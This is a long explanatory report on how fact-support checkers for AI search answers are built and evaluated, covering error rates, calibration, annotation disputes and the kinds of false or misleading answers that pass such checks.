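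If the assistant had found no page about the oat bars and had made up the twelve illnesses, the claim would pass a test for contradiction. A provider held only to this test could improve its results by fetching fewer sources.

The difference between contradicting a claim and failing to support it also matters when there are sources. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check one language model's medical answers against retrieved text. The text supported 58.2% of the claims, contradicted 20.6%, and did neither for about 21%. Their hallucination rate counts only the contradicted claims, so a reader who saw that rate alone would assume that the other 79% were supported. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, a test for contradiction would have caught little more than a third of the unsupported claims.

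### From claims to a verdict on the answer

The strictest way to combine the verdicts on individual claims is to fail an answer if any of its claims fails. This is closest to what an injured person would want, because one false sentence can do harm. But if a checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will fail about 65% of answers made up of ten supported claims.

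A more lenient rule scores an answer by the share of its claims that pass. Google Cloud's overall score is roughly this share, and it is 0.54 for the answer with one correct sentence about Titanic and one about Brad Pitt. If the checker reads both parts of the company's notice together, two of the three oat bar claims pass, for a score of about 0.67. A provider that published every answer scoring above 0.6 would publish the oat bar answer, including the failed claim about twelve illnesses.

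Oukelmoun and colleagues use a rule that falls between these two. If the contradiction outweighs the support for any claim, the answer fails. Otherwise, they take the geometric mean of the claim scores (the nth root of the product of the n scores) and fail the answer if it is below 0.5. A single low score lowers a geometric mean much more than it would lower an ordinary average.

The oat bar answer fails outright because the notice contradicts its claim about illnesses. Suppose instead that the notice doesn't mention illness, so that claim scores 0.02, while the other two score 0.95. The geometric mean is 0.26, and the answer still fails. But if the answer has nine other claims that score 0.95, the mean is 0.65 and it passes. Under this rule, a long answer can pass despite an invented detail that the source doesn't mention, although a contradicted claim would make it fail regardless of length.

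### What to do with an answer that fails

The simplest response is to withhold the answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers a check that blocks any answer scoring below a threshold and shows a fixed message instead. Customers can also let the answer through and only record the failure, according to AWS's *API GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig*. A provider that chose the second setting could say it checks every answer, but the check would protect nobody. The provider would also have a record that its own software had flagged the sentence about the twelve people before the public saw it.

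A provider could instead show the answer with a warning. This might help a careful reader, but the bar maker would still see the false sentence under its name. The provider could also send the answer to a human reviewer, who might see at once that the notice reports no illnesses. A search engine produces answers so fast that people could review only a tiny fraction of those that fail, so human review makes most sense for complaints and a few dangerous topics.

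The remaining options change the answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three of them on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims and tried to repair the 3,014 that scored below 0.50. One method deleted each of these claims, another replaced it with a sentence from the source where it could, and a third had a language model rewrite it. The software checked each replacement or rewrite before accepting it, and deleted the claim if none passed.

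One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deleting the whole claim removed both, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacing a claim with a sentence from the source sometimes worked badly. The software replaced a claim that a restaurant's ambiance was classy and casual with a complaint about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming".

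Deletion left 64.3% of the text on average, and rewriting left 80.1%. According to one of the three language models used to check the results, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 91.4% to 65.3% after deletion, 69.1% after replacement and 70.5% after rewriting. All three models gave the methods the same order, but their percentages differed widely. For the rewritten answers, the other two gave 65.2% and 97.7%. Even the most lenient model flagged unsupported content in about three quarters of the original answers where human annotators had found none, so only the order deserves much trust.

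The software also edited 83.5% of those clean answers. When it used deletion, it removed an average of 2.69 claims from each answer it edited. Some of these may have been errors that the annotators missed, but deletion can also remove good information. If an answer about the oat bars correctly warned of undeclared nuts, and the checker read a page that didn't mention them, deletion would remove the warning.

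Deleting the unsupported claim from the original oat bar answer would leave "The company recalled its oat bars in March 2026." A good rewrite would be "The company recalled two batches of its oat bars in March 2026 as a precaution", which is more useful to a customer and fairer to the company.

The system can also look for evidence it lacks. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether a model would do this. The test, run in August 2026, used Qwen3-32B, an open language model running on a local computer. In each of 64 tasks, the model saw a small table with one value missing and had to say whether exactly one candidate met certain conditions. It could look up the missing value, and its instructions told it not to guess. In 21 tasks it gave a firm answer without looking. Ten of these answers were wrong, and eleven were right by luck.

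A separate program detected that the missing value could change the answer, looked it up and gave it to the model. The model then corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven it had got right by chance, which now had support. The number of correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and no correct answer became wrong.

Bronder also gave the model another turn without any new information, and it changed none of the 21 answers. In a larger experiment with new tasks, the model gave 33 unsupported answers. It withdrew all 33 when it received the missing value, which showed that they were wrong, and none when it received an equally long reply with no information. At least for this model, another turn helped only when it supplied the missing evidence.

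These tasks were artificial, and the program had exact information about which value was missing and where to find it. No program has this information about the web. Every correction changed a firm answer to "not established". Bronder did not test whether new evidence could turn a cautious answer into a correct firm one. A second search about the oat bars might find a hospital's report. If it only returned the company's notice again, the provider would still have to delete the claim, rewrite it or withhold the answer.

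## How often checkers miss unsupported claims and flag supported ones

Current checkers judge about four items in five correctly when supported and unsupported text count equally. They differ much more in how often they miss unsupported text and how often they flag supported text. Liu and colleagues ran five decision models and one general language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, on 2,675 answers from the RAGTruth test collection. Six older language models had written the answers by summarising documents, answering questions or turning data into prose. Human annotators had marked every stretch that contradicted the source or added to it. An answer with at least one marked stretch counted as unsupported, and 943 answers (35%) did.

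Three of the checkers tied on balanced accuracy:

| Checker | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |

The other three checkers did worse, and they also erred in opposite directions. OpenAI's decision model, gpt-6-luna, missed only 2% of the unsupported answers but flagged 70% of the supported ones. Cloudflare's clef missed 60% of the unsupported answers and flagged 3% of the supported ones.

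Some of the contrast in the table may come from using the same 0.5 threshold for every checker, rather than from how well the models tell good answers from bad.

### What these rates mean for 1,000 answers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported. Perplexity's model catches about 68 of them (68.5%) and wrongly flags about 29 of the 900 supported answers (3.2%). Of its 97 flags, 70% are correct, and about 32 unsupported answers reach the public. With gpt-6-sol, only 6 unsupported answers reach the public, but it raises 353 flags, of which 27% are correct.

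The same sums for other base rates, assuming that the error rates stay the same, come out as follows:

| Unsupported answers per 1,000 | Checker | Answers flagged | Flags that are right | Unsupported answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Perplexity's model | 228 | 90% | 95 |
| 300 | jev | 339 | 70% | 62 |
| 300 | gpt-6-sol | 484 | 58% | 18 |
| 100 | Perplexity's model | 97 | 70% | 32 |
| 100 | jev | 209 | 38% | 21 |
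| 100 | gpt-6-sol | 353 | 27% | 6 |
| 20 | Perplexity's model | 45 | 30% | 6 |
| 20 | jev | 157 | 10% | 4 |
| 20 | gpt-6-sol | 301 | 6% | 1 |

The audits of public AI answers suggest that around 30% of whole answers are unsupported. The rate might be 2% for a much better service, or for a subject on which the assistant seldom goes wrong. At 2%, gpt-6-sol flags 15 supported answers for every unsupported one it catches. As a provider improves its answers, a larger share of its checker's flags will therefore be wrong, even though the checker is as good as before.

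Running two checkers doesn't remove the problem, even though Perplexity's model and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4% of the answers. If the provider blocks an answer when either checker flags it, the false-alarm rate is at least gpt-6-sol's 28.8%. If it blocks an answer only when both flag it, the miss rate is at least the 31.5% of Perplexity's model. Liu and colleagues had more success with a cascade, which sent jev the fifth of answers on which Perplexity's model was least confident and used jev's verdict for those. This raised balanced accuracy slightly, to 84.6%, or to 84.2% when they used separate data to choose the share of answers to send.

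### Which errors get through

Checkers caught answers with several errors more often than answers with one, because each error gives them another chance to flag the answer. Perplexity's model caught 96% of the RAGTruth answers with three or more marked errors, but only 57% of those with one. The figures were 98% and 71% for jev, and 99% and 91% for gpt-6-sol. The rates were lower still for answers whose only errors were ones the annotators had classed as subtle. Perplexity's model caught 42% of these, jev 55% and gpt-6-sol 78%. The oat bar answer is in the single-error group, with one invented detail in an otherwise reasonable sentence.

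Checkers can also be less accurate on answers from stronger models. Perplexity's model had a balanced accuracy of 85% on answers by the weaker Llama 2 and Mistral models, but only 54% on answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where guessing would score 50%. Jev also fell, to 66%, while gpt-6-sol stayed at about 80% on both groups. The models behind today's search answers are several generations newer than GPT-4. If they also make fewer and subtler mistakes, the decision models' overall score of about 82.6% overstates their accuracy on current answers, though the test did not measure this directly.

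Many published scores come from errors that researchers planted, and these are easier to catch. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared checkers on planted and natural errors. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of unsupported answers that a checker catches (recall) and the share of its flags that are right (precision):

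F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One study tested checkers on both planted and natural errors. The planted errors came from HaluEval, a collection in which GPT-3.5 deliberately wrote wrong answers. A language model fine-tuned for the study on similar examples scored 0.996, while checkers without such training scored between 0.83 and 0.87. The natural errors came from three collections, including the study's own, TRIVIA+, which has 3,224 answers by three language models. No checker reached 0.7 on any of these collections, and the fine-tuned model fell to 0.66 on TRIVIA+.

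One likely reason is that models write deliberate errors in a recognisable style, which the fine-tuned checker may have learned to spot. When Chen and colleagues plotted the texts by similarity, the planted errors formed a separate group, while the natural errors lay among the supported answers. A vendor's near-perfect score therefore means little unless we know whether the errors in the test were planted or natural.

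The best checker on TRIVIA+ was an ordinary LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a careful prompt. It caught 82% of the unsupported answers, but 40% of its flags were wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, so a current model might well do better. A newer judge would not necessarily close the gap between planted and natural errors, though, because that gap is a property of the test.

### Long sources and whole web pages

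A web page is usually much longer than the passages in these tests. TRIVIA+ includes sources of up to 94,000 characters. For all six checkers, F1 was lower on sources of over 5,000 characters (perhaps 800 words) than on sources of under 1,000, by between 0.09 and 0.23. It fell least for the plain LLM judge, from 0.71 to 0.62, and most for a method that compares an answer with several other answers from the same model, from 0.74 to 0.51. F1 also depends on the base rate, so part of the drop could come from a different mix of supported and unsupported answers in the long group.

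Newer checkers lose less accuracy as sources get longer. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested two unnamed commercial decision models on LLM-AggreFact, a public test of 29,320 claims from eleven collections, each with a source text and a human verdict. Both models had a balanced accuracy of about 80% on sources of under 200 words and about 74.5% on sources of 800 words or more. Hobbs and Hinson sell a competing product, which puts questions about each part of a claim to both models. If the two do not confidently agree that the claim is supported, the product also questions a general model. Its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 77% between the same two source lengths.

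A long answer can make an error harder to catch, just as a long source can. One of the eleven collections pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, most of which are right. One of the two decision models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries in that collection. The combined system caught 33, in some cases because it read the summary one sentence at a time.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* comes closer to what a search engine would have to do, because it gave eight LLM judges the content of each cited web page. The judges checked 624 claim-citation pairs from one long report on 25 topics. The researchers had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing "infinite" to "finite" in a definition of the Taylor series. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the crude ones. But they also rejected between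 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model) of the good citations.

The errors in that report were planted, so the 86% is probably too high for natural ones. The rejections of good citations are more worrying for a provider, because those claims had not been altered. A model reading a whole page may miss the supporting sentence, or may require the page to confirm every word. The prompt instructed the judges to fail anything missing or unverifiable, and a more lenient prompt might have changed the balance between missed errors and wrongly rejected citations.

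More evidence doesn't always make checkers more accurate, at least in law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that giving language models the text of the cited page made them flag fewer supported claims, but raised the rate at which they missed unsupported ones by 1 to 25 percentage points. A page about the same legal doctrine as a claim looks much like support, even when it doesn't establish the claim.

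### Answers from search engines

The claims in LLM-AggreFact most like those in an AI Overview are the 1,088 taken from an early study of AI search engines. On these, the two decision models passed 91% to 92% of the supported claims but caught only 55% and 58% of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's combined system passed 86% of the supported claims and caught 69% of the unsupported ones. These are not weak checkers, since the combined system's overall LLM-AggreFact score of 79.5% is level with that of the best system on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

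A smaller test gave much better results for recent general models. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people each labelled a separate sample of about 100 claims from AI search answers. One labelled 46 claims unsupported and 55 supported. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 and GPT-5.2 missed one, and each wrongly flagged 3 to 5 of the 55. Agreement with the other person's labels was lower. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that person considered supported, apparently because the model was stricter about overstatement.

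Gemini missed none of the unsupported claims in the sample, but its miss rate in use could still be high. The researchers drew half of the claims from those Gemini had flagged and half from those it had passed, so they checked only about 50 passed claims. Even though all of these were supported, as many as 6% of all the claims Gemini passes could still be unsupported. Suppose Gemini flagged 100 of 1,000 claims in a live service, 90 of them correctly. If 6% of the 900 passed claims were unsupported, Gemini would have missed 54 of the 144 unsupported claims, or more than a third. The true figure may be far lower, but this sample can't establish that.

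In the same test, Grok 4.1 Fast missed 7 of the 46 unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues used this model as the checker in their audit of AI Overviews, so their figure of 11% for unsupported claims may be somewhat low.

### A good score may not carry over

Ding and colleagues tested whether a provider could pick a checker by its published score. They compared eight automatic scorers on four sets of AI answers collected in an earlier test, AttributionBench (2024). A general entailment model did best on short factual claims, with an AUROC of 0.90 (0.5 is chance), but fell to 0.53 on long explanatory answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers. None of the eight was close to the best on all four sets.

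Answer length does not fully explain the collapse. On a fifth set, which also had long answers but used short quotations as evidence, the same entailment model was again the best, at 0.80. Long evidence may be the cause, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

On the set from AI search engines, the eight scorers scored between 0.77 and 0.84, and a simple count of words shared with the source (0.82) did slightly better than the purpose-built MiniCheck (0.78). Word counts are nearly useless for detecting small alterations, and on a test with short edited claims the same count scored 0.62, compared with 0.81 for MiniCheck. Perhaps unsupported sentences in search answers more often depart from the source entirely and so share few words with it.

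Ding and colleagues then tried the obvious rule of choosing the scorer with the best average on three of the sets and using it on the fourth. The chosen scorer fell an average of 0.17 short of the best one for that set, compared with only 0.04 when MiniCheck was used on every set. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 across the sets but failed to return a usable score for 15% of the items.

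The checkers all do badly on ExpertQA, a set of AI answers, with citations, to questions that specialists wrote about their own fields. Readers are least able to notice mistakes in answers to such questions. The leading systems on LLM-AggreFact have a balanced accuracy of 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, and the best of Ding and colleagues' eight scorers had an AUROC of 0.62.

### What a checker's confidence is worth

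If a checker's scores were reliable, a provider could publish the confident cases and send the doubtful ones to something slower. A checker is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, and overconfident if it is right less often. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and calculates

ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

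Suppose a checker gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 for the first 100 verdicts and zero for the second 100, so the average calibration error is 0.05.

Liu and colleagues measured confidence across five kinds of mistake, including missing support. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points for jev, Perplexity's model and two other decision models, and by 16 points for gpt-6-sol. gpt-6-sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Checking only the verdicts below 90% confidence would therefore find less than a third of its errors. The comparison is a little unfair, because gpt-6-sol had to state its confidence in its reply, while the decision models returned the probabilities of their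 labels.

Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration on each kind of text. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for jev on 44 tests of AI failures, six of them about unsupported claims. Its calibration error was only 0.047 when the verdicts were pooled, but 0.168 within a typical test, where chance alone would produce about 0.074. Suppose jev gives an average probability of error of 10% on each of two equally large sets of answers. If 2% of the first set and 18% of the second are unsupported, its average is right for the two together but wrong for each. A provider that sets one threshold for both sports and medicine could therefore be relying on probabilities that are too high for one and too low for the other.

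Confidence scores are still useful for ranking verdicts. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of jev's verdicts that were furthest from 50%, its median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. Agreement between models also helps. Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models both rated a claim as supported with high confidence in 20% of cases, and 98.7% of those claims were supported, compared with 78% across the whole test. A provider can therefore be nearly certain about a minority of its claims, but the rest are harder to check.

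### When people disagree about the right verdict

All these error rates are measured against human labels, which are often wrong or open to dispute. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds for TRIVIA+. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six opinions on each sentence.

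Even rare labelling errors can distort a miss rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and annotators mislabel 5% of each kind. They will correctly label 95 of the unsupported claims and wrongly label 45 supported claims as unsupported, so 140 claims will be labelled unsupported. A perfect checker would pass the 45 mislabelled claims, and its measured miss rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32%. Some of the misses in published tests are probably labelling errors of this kind.

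Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked disputed labels in two older collections of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for unsupported content in 1,835 summaries, and two human reviewers then re-examined 141 cases in which at least one model had disagreed with the label. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points.

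This probably overstates how often the models were right. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them. They also did not review cases in which both models agreed with the label, so they would have missed any errors shared by all three. They disagreed with each other on 12% of the cases from one collection and 17% from the other. Some claims have no verdict that all careful readers would accept, such as the claim that the company recalled "its oat bars".

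Experts also make errors when checking claims. In a trial for *DeepFact* (2026), which concerns long AI research reports, a single difficult claim could take hours to check. Annotators with doctoral training in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more errors on reports about another branch.

Testing a checker against labels from another language model can be misleading. In a test by Chen and colleagues, one LLM judge scored an F1 of 0.93 against a language model's labels but 0.69 against human labels. Ding and colleagues compared the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models reached 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. Either the models make the same mistakes or they share a stricter standard, and the agreement figures alone can't show which.

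### What a provider could honestly state

Any single error rate would be misleading without the kind of text it applies to. The following ranges come from tests with human or human-reviewed labels:

| Kind of text | Unsupported items missed | Supported items flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers from supplied sources, three best checkers | 6–32% | 3–29% | Liu and colleagues |
| Claims from AI search answers, decision models and a combined system | 31–45% | 8–14% | Hobbs and Hinson |
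| Claims against cited web pages, planted errors, LLM judges | up to 14% | 18–47% | *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* |
| Specialists' questions, decision models and a combined system | 41–49% | 30–40% | Hobbs and Hinson |

The low ends of a row do not go together, because the checker with the fewest misses usually has the most false alarms.

A provider that checks ordinary search answers with a fast decision model could say that the model misses roughly four in ten unsupported claims and wrongly flags about one in ten supported ones. A strong general model would miss fewer unsupported claims but raise more false alarms. The general model that Hobbs and Hinson used missed about 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 20% of supported ones, averaged over the eleven collections of LLM-AggreFact. A provider could honestly claim that gpt-6-sol catches 94% of unsupported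 answers only if it limited the claim to answers like those in RAGTruth and added that the model also flags more than a quarter of supported ones.

Checkers may do better in narrow uses with short, clear sources. The checker in *GANDR* (2026) reads legal answers claim by claim. It caught 87.5% of the claims that two annotators with legal training said needed attention, and 80% of its flags matched their judgment. The 87.5% is an upper limit, because the annotators saw only the claims that the software had split off, and the researchers kept only the 131 claims on which both annotators agreed. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model compared clinical claims with short quotations. It agreed with one annotator on 91% of 70 pairs and with the other on 89%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Both annotators accepted all 30 claims that the model had rated fully supported.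 Checking a claim against one quotation is much easier than checking it against a whole page.

On specialist questions, checkers today do only a little better than chance. A provider that wanted to use one on medical or legal searches would need evidence from its own answers in that field that the checker works.

Measuring how often a checker misses unsupported claims takes a lot of reading. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported, and the checker misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would pass 820 of 1,000 claims, and only 10 of those would be unsupported. Reviewers who read 300 passed claims would find about four errors, too few to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 5% or 20%. They would have to read several thousand, ideally without knowing the checker's verdicts.

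## What a passed check leaves unproved

A checker that judged support perfectly would still pass some false and harmful answers. It compares an answer with the text the search fetched, so it cannot detect a mistake in that text or a misleading arrangement of correct facts.

### Wrong and outdated sources

Suppose a satirical website reports that twelve people went to hospital with boredom after eating a company's oat bars. An assistant misses the joke and writes that twelve people went to hospital after eating them. The claim passes because the source supports it. It would also pass if the source were a careless news report or a page that someone had planted to mislead the assistant.

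In the tests by Vykopal and colleagues, GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site in 15% of conversations, GPT-4o in 14%, and Qwen Chat and Perplexity in about 4%. On average, low-credibility sources supported at most 1.4% of any assistant's statements. But when Qwen Chat cited a low-credibility source, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer rested on such sources, and a support check would pass all of those statements. The test questions were about disputed claims, so these rates are probably lower for ordinary searches.

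A provider could exclude sites with poor credibility ratings, but many sites have no rating. Xu and colleagues found ratings for only 60% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. A rating also describes a whole site, and even reputable sites publish mistakes.

A page can also become wrong after publication. Late in 2025, a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the AI overview stated that there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death, although a headline below it mentioned his death. If the search had fetched only pages from before Hogan died, a support check would have passed an answer that he was alive.

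### Sources that disagree

An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. The Miami Herald reports that the overview cited three pages. One gave no date, one was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both 1986 and 1987.

A checker that looks only for the best supporting sentence would find 1987 on the Wikipedia page and pass the claim. If it also looked for contradictions, it would detect the conflict but could not determine which year was right. If Wikipedia had given only 1987, neither kind of check would have found a problem unless the search had also fetched the Gleaner's report.

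In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4% of claims. For example, one page dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another to 2024. The 1.4% covers only conflicts among pages that the overview cited. A support test cannot detect a conflict with a page that the search never fetched, so such audits cannot measure how common those conflicts are.

### Missing qualifications

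In January 2026, the Guardian found that AI Overviews answered searches about liver blood tests with numerical ranges. The overviews did not explain that normal values depend on age, sex, ethnicity, medication and other illnesses, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. A patient might therefore mistake an abnormal result for a normal one. Google later removed some of its health summaries.

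A support check would pass the ranges if the cited page listed them, even if the next paragraph explained the exceptions. Search Engine Journal's article about the investigation, *The Guardian*, gives Google's reply that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews link to reputable sources. The missing part of a screenshot could matter if it contained the qualification, but linking to reputable sources does not answer a complaint that the summary left something out.

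Omissions may cause most of the serious harm from AI medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search for sources before answering. They used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed.

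Even a perfect support checker would therefore have missed more than four in five of these severe errors. It might have missed some of the others too, since a source can support bad advice. The clinical tools made fewer errors than the general models, however, so searching for sources seems to help even where checking them does not. The questions came from doctors looking at a patient's record, and the share of omissions could differ for the short questions people type into a search engine.

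### Correct sentences that mislead together

An answer might read, "The company recalled two batches of oat bars in March. The same month, twelve guests fell ill at a wedding in the town." The recall notice supports the first sentence and a local newspaper supports the second. Most readers would conclude that the oat bars made the guests ill, which neither source states.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers detect this kind of deception. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model split each into events. An algorithm shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the reordered version, her outing with John comes first and seems to provoke the violence.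 Human reviewers checked a sample and found that nearly all the new stories in it kept the individual events intact but changed the meaning.

A method that checked each fact separately had an AUROC of just over 0.50, barely better than chance. The best result was 0.64, from GPT-4o mini reading the whole story at once. Newer models would probably do better at reading whole stories, but a checker that goes claim by claim cannot detect the problem, however good its model. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also compares the order of events, and it scored over 8% higher than the other methods that check small units. Their checker would not help with the wedding guests example, because that answer puts the events in the right order.

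Similar names can also let a claim about the wrong company pass. Suppose two food companies have almost the same name, and only one has been convicted of selling contaminated flour. An answer about the other company could cite a real source for the conviction, and the claim will pass if it gives only the shared part of the name.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that language models readily merge facts about different people who share a name. They collected 500 names shared by several people on Wikipedia and asked five models to write a biography for each from retrieved passages. One model gave Dick Hanley the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of an American football figure (1970). Wikipedia supported every fact in the paragraph, so a standard claim-by-claim score was 100%, even though no such man existed.

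Their remedy is to group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, find the person who best fits them, and check the whole group against that person's page alone. This lowered scores by 8% to 16% for two of the models. ChatGPT mixed people up much less. The original verdicts were correct for the claims as written, because "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of one Dick Hanley. A claim that named "Dick Hanley, the swimmer" would have failed the check, so a provider can prevent some of these errors by having the splitter write more specific claims.

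### Citations added to claims from memory

A model can write a claim from memory and then cite a page that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation and report it for up to 57% of citations, though that figure comes from a test designed to provoke it. Sometimes the model also seems to make up the link. For four of the OpenAI models that Rao and colleagues tested, every dead link was invented, which suggests that the models did not copy those links from search results.

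In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory even when given sources. They gave six small open models 800 factual questions each, with five retrieved passages per question. A program looked for a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and asked the model the question again. The model had used the passages if its new answer contained the false number, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original one.

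For a question about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the program changed 1977 to 1952 in the passages. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the altered passages. On another question, the model followed the passages and gave a false but fully supported answer, that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory, depending on the model. An earlier version of the test left the titles unchanged, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depends on how implausible the false year is. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the program moved the year by two to five years and 16.3% when the shift was 120 to 200 years. Some of the answers counted as ignoring the source are therefore reasonable rejections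 of an absurd date.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 35 times and cited a passage each time. None of the cited passages contained the number in the answer, because the program had removed that number from every passage. But when the model used the passages and cited one, the cited passage contained the answer's number 96.5% of the time.

The entailment model that Abbas and colleagues used did not reliably separate answers from memory from answers based on the passages. Its AUROC was 0.532, with an interval of 0.415 to 0.646 that includes chance. This should have been an easy test, because the checker only had to detect that the number in the claim was missing from the passage. On average, the model even gave the answers from memory a higher support score (0.329) than the answers from the passages (0.214). Three other entailment models did no better when they compared the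 claims with all the retrieved passages.

That failure is a checker error, because the passages did not support the 35 claims and the right verdict was "unsupported" every time. Since no passage agreed with these claims, they cannot be explained by Abbas and colleagues' argument that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. The entailment model may have failed to detect a single wrong number in a passage that otherwise matched. It may also have been bad at this kind of text, since it gave low scores even to claims whose number was in the passage. Abbas and colleagues did not test LLM judges, which might well detect a mismatch such as 1952 versus 1977.

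A passed check also doesn't show whether the model took the claim from the page it cited. The original passages gave the year as 1977. If the model had answered from memory and cited one of them, a checker would have been right to pass the claim, because the page supported it. Even a perfectly accurate support checker couldn't detect this, because the claim and the page would look the same if the model had read the page carefully. Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. This worked better than chance, but even at the best setting more than half of the flags were wrong.

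Whether a claim came from the page or from the model's memory matters little to an injured person as long as the page supports it. It matters more when the page changes. If the oat bar company corrects its notice and the model keeps repeating the old version from memory, the answer is wrong even though it links to the correction. The experiment closely resembles this situation, except that its new numbers were false. A good checker would catch the mismatch without needing to know where the claim came from.

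### True claims that a strict check removes

A strict check can also withhold correct answers when it works as intended. In Oumi's audit, 91 of every 100 AI Overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39 were both correct and fully supported. A rule that withheld every overview with an unsupported claim would have withheld 52 correct ones and at most 9 wrong ones. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because some of the 52 probably contained wrong details and because Oumi compared the overviews with short passages instead of whole pages. It would still be hard to persuade a search company to accept this trade.

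Deleting only the unsupported claims does less harm, but it can still remove the most useful part of an answer. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 48% of the claims in the climate category had support. Most of these searches were about the weather, and Google appears to have taken the temperatures and forecasts from a live data feed. By the time the researchers saved the cited pages, often hours or days later, the figures had changed. Answers about school closures had the same problem. A provider can run its check immediately, so it would lose fewer of these claims, but it would have to give the checker access to the data feed. Otherwise the check might delete a correct warning that a school is closed tomorrow.

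A checker could exempt claims that need no source. HallOumi++, Oumi's checker, has separate labels for claims that are "inferred" or "common knowledge". But a checker can only recognise common knowledge by relying on its own memory, and relying on memory is how many unsupported claims arise.

Deleting unsupported claims is riskiest in medicine, where it can remove correct advice to have an urgent blood test because no retrieved page mentions one. The answer's support score rises, but the patient doesn't see the advice. Omissions of this kind accounted for most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found.

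### How far support is a substitute for truth

A defender of the check could accept all of this and reply that support is the one property a provider can test without investigating the world. Somebody has to telephone hospitals to find out whether twelve people fell ill, but a program can check whether the notice includes that claim using only two texts the provider already has. Support also helps readers check for themselves. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked in the Miami Herald article.

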